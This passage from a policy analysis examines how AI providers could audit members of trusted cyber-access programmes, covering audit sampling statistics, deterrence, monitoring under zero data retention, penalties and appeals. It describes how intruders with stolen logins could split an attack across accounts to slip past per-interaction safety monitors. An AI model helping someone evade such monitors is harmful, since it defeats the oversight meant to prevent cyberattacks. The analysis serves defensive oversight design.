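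Audits of risky members also reveal little about the others. Suppose the provider finds false claims by 15 of the 50 middle-tier members it chose by risk, and by four of 40 chosen at random from the other 200. The best estimate is then that 20 of those 200 members have made a false claim, and 35 in the whole tier. Applying the 30 per cent rate from the first group to the whole tier would give 75, which is probably too high because the provider chose that group for its higher risk. The provider can also use the comparison to test its risk ranking. If both groups had the same rate of false claims, it would have little reason to keep using the ranking.

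Random selection also makes audits harder to avoid. If a provider audits only members with more than 50 users, a firm can avoid an audit by keeping to 50 or fewer.

The provider should draw the sample from its own access records on a fixed date. If a sampled member is slow to reply, the provider shouldn't replace it with a more cooperative one, because members with something to hide have more reason to be slow.

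### What 60 random audits can establish

If all 60 base-tier members pass, some of the other 1,640 may still have made false claims. If a share *f* of the tier has done so, the chance that 60 random picks miss all of them is about (1 − f)⁶⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to one in 20:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

That is about 83 organisations, assuming that an audit catches every false claim. If audits catch only 80 per cent of false claims, the bound rises to 6.1 per cent, or about 103 organisations.

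If six of the 60 fail, the sample failure rate is 10 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method for small samples, runs from roughly 5 to 20 per cent, or about 80 to 340 organisations. That range is too wide for planning repairs, but it is enough to reject a claim that nearly every organisation complies.

Refusals can change the result greatly. Suppose 50 members pass and ten refuse the audit. If the provider leaves out the ten, it can report an upper bound of 5.8 per cent on the failure rate. If it counts them as failures, the interval for that rate is about 9 to 28 per cent. A provider should publish the number of refusals beside the result.

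To bring the upper bound down to 1 per cent, a provider would need 299 audits without a failure. It could combine several years of results, but only if the requirements stayed the same. Anthropic's change to Defense logins on 15 December would make earlier MFA results unusable for this purpose.

The provider also shouldn't combine the tiers and report one failure rate for the 200 audits, because the top tier accounts for a quarter of the audits but only 2.5 per cent of the members.

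### When a false claim stops paying

An audit can also discourage false claims before anyone makes them. For a member that weighs costs and benefits, misreporting does not pay when:

p × d × L > G

Here *p* is the yearly chance of an audit, *d* is the chance that the audit detects the false claim, *L* is what the member loses if that happens, and *G* is what it gains each year from the false claim.

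Suppose a company saves $20,000 a year by claiming a security control it doesn't have, and would lose $200,000 if caught. If an audit detects the false claim 80 per cent of the time, the yearly chance of an audit must be above 20,000 ÷ (0.8 × 200,000), or one in eight, for the company's expected loss to exceed its saving.

| Tier | Lowest yearly chance of an audit | Expected yearly loss from a false claim |
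|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 100% | $160,000 |
| **Middle** | 20% | $32,000 |
| **Base** | 3.5% | About $5,600 |

The base tier falls well short of the $20,000 needed. Getting its members above one in eight would take 213 audits, more than the programme's whole budget would cover.

Cheaper audits could close this gap. Anthropic's lowest tier has only two attested controls, and an assessor could check both on a video call. If a remote check costs a quarter as much as a visit, the budget for 60 visits pays for 240 checks, which raises a member's yearly chance of being checked to 14 per cent. That is enough to deter the company in the example if the remote check detects at least 71 per cent of false claims. A lowest-tier member's gain from a false claim is likely to be well below $20,000, because ordinary MFA costs little.

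The loss varies widely between members. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that competitive advantage in cybersecurity now comes partly from access to models. A security company that has built its services around a model could lose far more than $200,000, while someone who hunts bugs as a weekend hobby may lose little or no income.

OpenAI's contract can add to the loss. The August 2026 version of its *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* treats a false or misleading statement in a customer's application as a material breach. If someone uses the customer's credentials in violation of the terms and a third party claims damages from OpenAI, the customer must cover them. The usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply, with an exception for government bodies that cannot legally accept this term.

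#### The inspection game

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) modelled offenders as weighing the gain from an offence against the chance and size of the penalty. Later models also give the inspector a choice. *Inspection Games* (2002), a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, covers cases in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone follows agreed rules.

In a simple version of the game, if every member is honest, the provider has no reason to pay for audits and stops, so members can then gain by lying. If the provider audits everyone, members stop lying and the audits seem wasteful again. The game is stable only when both sides act unpredictably, with the provider auditing just often enough that members gain nothing by lying, and some members lying anyway.

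George Tsebelis pointed out in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989) that, in this kind of equilibrium, a harsher penalty leads the inspector to check less often and leaves the rate of violations unchanged. A provider can avoid this by committing to an audit rate in advance, which Avenhaus and colleagues discuss as inspector leadership. If the provider publishes a rate above one in eight and keeps to it, lying stays unprofitable even in years when the provider would rather not spend money on audits. The provider should publish the rate but not the names of the members it will visit.

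#### Where the model fails

The model assumes that members know when their claims are false. Larkfield's administrator did not know, so a larger penalty would have made a difference only if it had led the administrator to ask the testers about their laptops before making the claim. OpenAI's form encourages this kind of checking by requiring the person who submits it to certify that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge after making appropriate inquiries.

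The model fails in another way for state-backed applicants. For a government that wants to attack a power grid, access may be worth far more than $20,000. If it applies through a front company, losing the account does it almost no harm, because the company exists only to get one. Even certain detection would not deter such an applicant. A provider has to stop it at admission, or limit the damage by auditing high-risk newcomers in their first few weeks.

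The loss may also fall on someone other than the person who made the claim. A manager who expects to leave next year may be happy to save the $20,000 now.

### When to check again

A yearly audit can miss a change that happens the following week, so four kinds of event should prompt a new check before the next audit.

| Event | How the provider could learn of it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Breach** | The member's report, news coverage or signs of a stolen login | Login methods, open sessions, keys, and any computer the intruder reached |
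| **Merger or sale** | The company register, a new email domain or a new identity provider | Ownership, then every control that depends on the new owner's systems |
| **New users** | The provider's own user list | Each new person's login and, where the tier requires them, device and screening |
| **Unusual use** | Monitoring of requests and logins | Who used the account, and how they got in |

A merger can invalidate a favourable audit even if nobody breaks a rule. If a larger company bought Larkfield, it might move the testers to its own login system, which could accept codes sent by text message. The buyer might also operate in a country whose laws could force it to hand over access, so the provider would have to reconsider Larkfield's eligibility as well as its security.

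Under OpenAI's terms, customers must report material changes to the information in their application. They must also report immediately if they reasonably suspect that someone has used their credentials without authorisation. Failing to report a change is a material breach, as is making a false statement at the start. Anthropic's help page describes no such duty, although the programme terms may include one.

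A provider can automate some of these checks. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that requires separate approval, OpenAI verifies an organisation's security set-up before its staff can use the model. It also accepts requests only from network addresses on an allowlist. An organisation that moves its systems to a new network would presumably have to tell OpenAI before the model would work there.

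A problem with a product can also affect many members at once. OpenAI currently does not accept the TrustKey T110 or T120 hardware keys for individual access. If a provider withdrew its approval of a key that members already used, it would have to find every account that relied on that key, which it could do quickly if it had kept the registration records.

In the example programme, checks prompted by these events would use some of the middle tier's 50 risk-based audits. In the base tier, the provider should pay for them separately, because taking them from the 60 random audits would shrink the sample and widen the range of uncertainty.

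### What usage monitoring adds

Monitoring is most useful for finding stolen logins, because the member may not know about the theft. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports attempted misuse involving business customers' stolen credentials, which Anthropic found difficult to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour.

A provider also needs to compare requests over time. An intruder with three of Larkfield's logins could use one to find a flaw, another to write the exploit and the third to plan how to avoid detection. Each request might look ordinary for a penetration testing firm. Anthropic says it introduced 30-day data retention because misuse can be spread across sessions and accounts in this way.

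Thirty days is short compared with the time between audits. If Larkfield discovered in March that someone had stolen a login in January, Anthropic might already have deleted the intruder's first requests. A provider should therefore save the relevant records as soon as it learns of a possible breach.

#### Zero data retention and customer-held storage

With zero data retention, the provider has no stored prompts or responses to compare. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately. They could stop an obviously harmful request, but would probably miss an intruder who divides an attack among three accounts. Zero data retention covers only prompts and responses, so a provider may still have login times and network addresses.

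Both companies have developed ways to look for patterns without taking custody of the data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, which sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal but not the underlying prompts or responses. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a customer that combines it with zero data retention must set up storage under its own control. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention must use Private Safety Processing.

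| Arrangement | Who holds the prompts and outputs | Who receives a warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's standard retention** | Anthropic, for 30 days | Anthropic, whose staff can review it |
| **Enterprise Frontier Safeguards** | The customer, if it chooses its own storage | The customer |
| **Private Safety Processing with zero data retention** | The customer | OpenAI, without the content |

Anthropic's arrangement sends the warning to the customer. This works well when an outsider has stolen a bank's login, because the bank wants to catch the thief and has the staff to investigate. It works much less well when the customer itself is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the suspect. Customers can separately turn on customer-held storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review, so a reviewer needs to know which of these a member uses.

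OpenAI learns that something may be wrong, but it may have to ask the customer for the details, which a dishonest customer could delete. A provider could require members to preserve flagged records and show them to an independent assessor.

When OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August, it had not published the technical details. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders therefore couldn't check OpenAI's claim that it could trace patterns without its staff reading the content. OpenAI said it would publish a white paper when the rollout began in September.

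#### What a warning is worth

Even a good monitor produces many false alarms, because stolen logins are rare. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 members have a login stolen over a year, and the monitor flags 12 of them. If it also wrongly flags 3 per cent of the other members, that adds about 59. Of the 71 flagged members, 12, or about one in six, would have a stolen login. A warning therefore justifies calling the member the same day, but is weak grounds for removing it from the programme.

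A year without warnings doesn't show that a member's claims about its devices or staff are true. Larkfield's three testers used their personal laptops, but their requests were ordinary and gave no cause for a warning. A warning doesn't prove that a control is missing either, because a tester with a properly managed laptop can still misuse the model. An assessor should record monitoring results separately from the findings on each control.

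### From a deadline to removal

When an audit finds a fault, the provider needs options other than ignoring it or removing the member. Its response should depend on how much harm the fault could do and whether the member knew about it.

| Finding | Response | Access in the meantime | How the member gets it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest mistake affecting a few users** | Deadline to fix it | Continues for everyone else | Passes a retest |
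| **Missed deadline, or a control missing throughout the team** | Narrower tier | Lower tier only | Passes a retest for the higher tier |
| **Signs of an intruder, or refusal to provide evidence** | Suspension | None | Provides the evidence and passes a retest |
| **Deliberate false statement or misuse** | Removal | None | Applies again, with an audit before any access |

Larkfield belongs in the first row. Anthropic could have the administrator remove the three testers from the workspace that day. It could also give the firm 14 days to buy laptops and block logins from any other computer. The other nine testers could keep working. If Larkfield missed the deadline, Anthropic could move it down to Defense Access, where the filters stopped most of the CyScenarioBench trials.

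The provider should treat a member more leniently if it reports its own mistake. If the penalty for admitting to the laptops were as heavy as the penalty for concealing them, then under the deterrence condition Larkfield would have a reason to stay silent and hope that no assessor came. A short deadline with no other penalty gives a member less reason to hide a mistake. Organisations do sometimes leave known errors uncorrected. In one of the False Claims Act cases, MORSECORP left its false score in place for 11 months after learning the truth.

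#### What the providers say they can do

OpenAI's terms let it take any action it considers necessary to protect its services or business. It can suspend or end access without a refund, ask for more documents or assurances, or add conditions to continued use. It could therefore require an audit or set a deadline without first rewriting the contract.

Anthropic's public statement of its powers has become narrower. In October, Anthropic wrote that it "may review, narrow, or withdraw a grant" and gave no condition. The later version allows this at Anthropic's sole discretion "if we see activity that violates our policies". That may not cover a member that has never misused the model but lacks a control it attested to. The programme terms may give Anthropic a broader right, and a reviewer should check them before recommending a penalty.

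OpenAI already applies one penalty automatically to individual members. They can lose approval if they turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying hardware key. They keep their ordinary account and chats. Restoring the setting doesn't restore their access, so they have to verify their identity again, and OpenAI may still refuse them. According to OpenAI's help page, existing members have until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements, which is a month later than the deadline reported in July.

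### Appeals

Neither company's help pages describe a full appeal against a tier decision. Anthropic advises a rejected organisation to apply again if something has changed or it has stronger evidence. This helps an organisation that forgot a document, but not one that believes Anthropic misread what it sent. A rejected organisation can still use the generally available models and any lower tier it already has.

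OpenAI is stricter about identity verification. Its support staff cannot override a decision or explain the checks behind it. One reason for secrecy is that a fraudster could use a detailed explanation to pass next time. But an honest applicant who doesn't know what went wrong may repeat the mistake. OpenAI says that when someone loses access because of their security settings or plan, its notice explains which requirement changed.

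Decisions about security controls need less secrecy. Telling Larkfield that three computers were missing from its inventory would not help an attacker. The provider should give the member the assessor's evidence, allow a retest, and have someone who took no part in the first decision review any dispute. If the dispute is over what "organization-controlled" means, the member could keep access at a lower tier until the review ends. If there are signs of an intruder, the account should stay suspended.

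Providers can also remove members' access by mistake, as OpenAI admitted it had done because of a technical fault in its verification process. A provider that finds such an error should restore access to members who still qualify, without making them reapply.

### The burden on small defenders

When a provider selects a member for audit at random, the provider should pay, because the member has done nothing to cause the audit. A large bank has staff who deal with auditors all year, but a small water utility may have one person who looks after its computers, and an open-source maintainer may work unpaid on software that thousands of companies use. These smaller defenders are the least able to pay $6,000 for an audit, and they may need a capable model more than the bank does because they can't hire a testing firm.

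Exempting small members altogether would be a mistake. An intruder who steals a water utility's login gets the same access as one who steals a bank's login at the same tier, and might also find a list of unrepaired flaws in the utility's systems.

#### OpenAI's $1 billion

OpenAI's $1 billion commitment of September 2026 makes access much more affordable, but it may help much less with security checks. Help Net Security describes the money as credit against OpenAI's own products, and OpenAI does not mention assessing recipients' security in the announcement. The credits presumably cost OpenAI less than their face value, whereas it would have to pay an outside assessor in cash.

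OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying does not guarantee eligibility, funding or use of a model. A week after the first announcement, however, OpenAI said it would approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue at half price. That makes admission simple for a town's emergency services, but the decision then rests mostly on identity, and a verified town can still have shared passwords.

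A rapid intake would also reduce the share of organisations audited. If 1,700 subsidised organisations joined the example programme's base tier, 60 audits would cover less than 2 per cent of that tier. Providers could support these new members in several ways without exempting them from checks.

| Option | What the provider still has to check | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subsidised assessment** | Every control in the tier | The member learns where it is weak | Finding a fault doesn't pay for the repair |
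| **Provider-hosted workspace** | Logins, users and the computers they connect from | The member doesn't have to build a secure workplace itself | The member's code has to leave its own systems |
| **Lower-capability tier** | Fewer controls | It is quick and cheap | The filters may block work the member needs |

Subsidising assessments would take only a small part of OpenAI's budget, since one per cent of $1 billion would pay for about 1,670 of them at $6,000 each. The money should also cover hardware keys and other basic repairs, or many utilities will receive a list of faults they can't afford to fix. OpenAI is already running a pilot with MS-ISAC, an organisation that shares threat information and helps public bodies respond to attacks. The pilot trains defenders to confirm and prioritise the model's findings. It could also train them to check their own logins and devices, and an assessor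 could then test a random sample.

In a provider-hosted workspace, the user logs in to a computer that the provider runs in the cloud. The provider controls the software, outbound connections and activity logs on that computer, so an assessor no longer has to test those at every utility. The user's own laptop is still a risk, because malware on it could take over the session. The cloud computer shouldn't connect directly to a water plant's controls, because an error there could affect the supply.

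Some defenders can get help without operating the most permissive models. Patch the Planet, which OpenAI built with the security firm Trail of Bits, combines models with expert review for open-source projects. By OpenAI's count, the project has identified 858 issues in 41 projects and produced 263 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 143. Some of the issues are still unconfirmed, so the accepted patches are better evidence that the service helps. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August. It has also added Mythos 5 to its Claude Security product.

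Lower-capability tiers are the easiest option to offer widely. OpenAI's standard models can review code and help with patches without special approval. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work on some models, including GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards at that level. A utility that needs help with old code and suspicious emails will probably lose little from this restriction. It may lose more if it needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable, but it could use an expert-run service for that.

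Most small defenders should therefore start with a lower tier or an expert-run service, and the minority that need to use a more permissive model directly should get subsidised assessments. A maintainer who works alone could get Defense Access, and the provider could pay an assessor to check the two controls on a video call.
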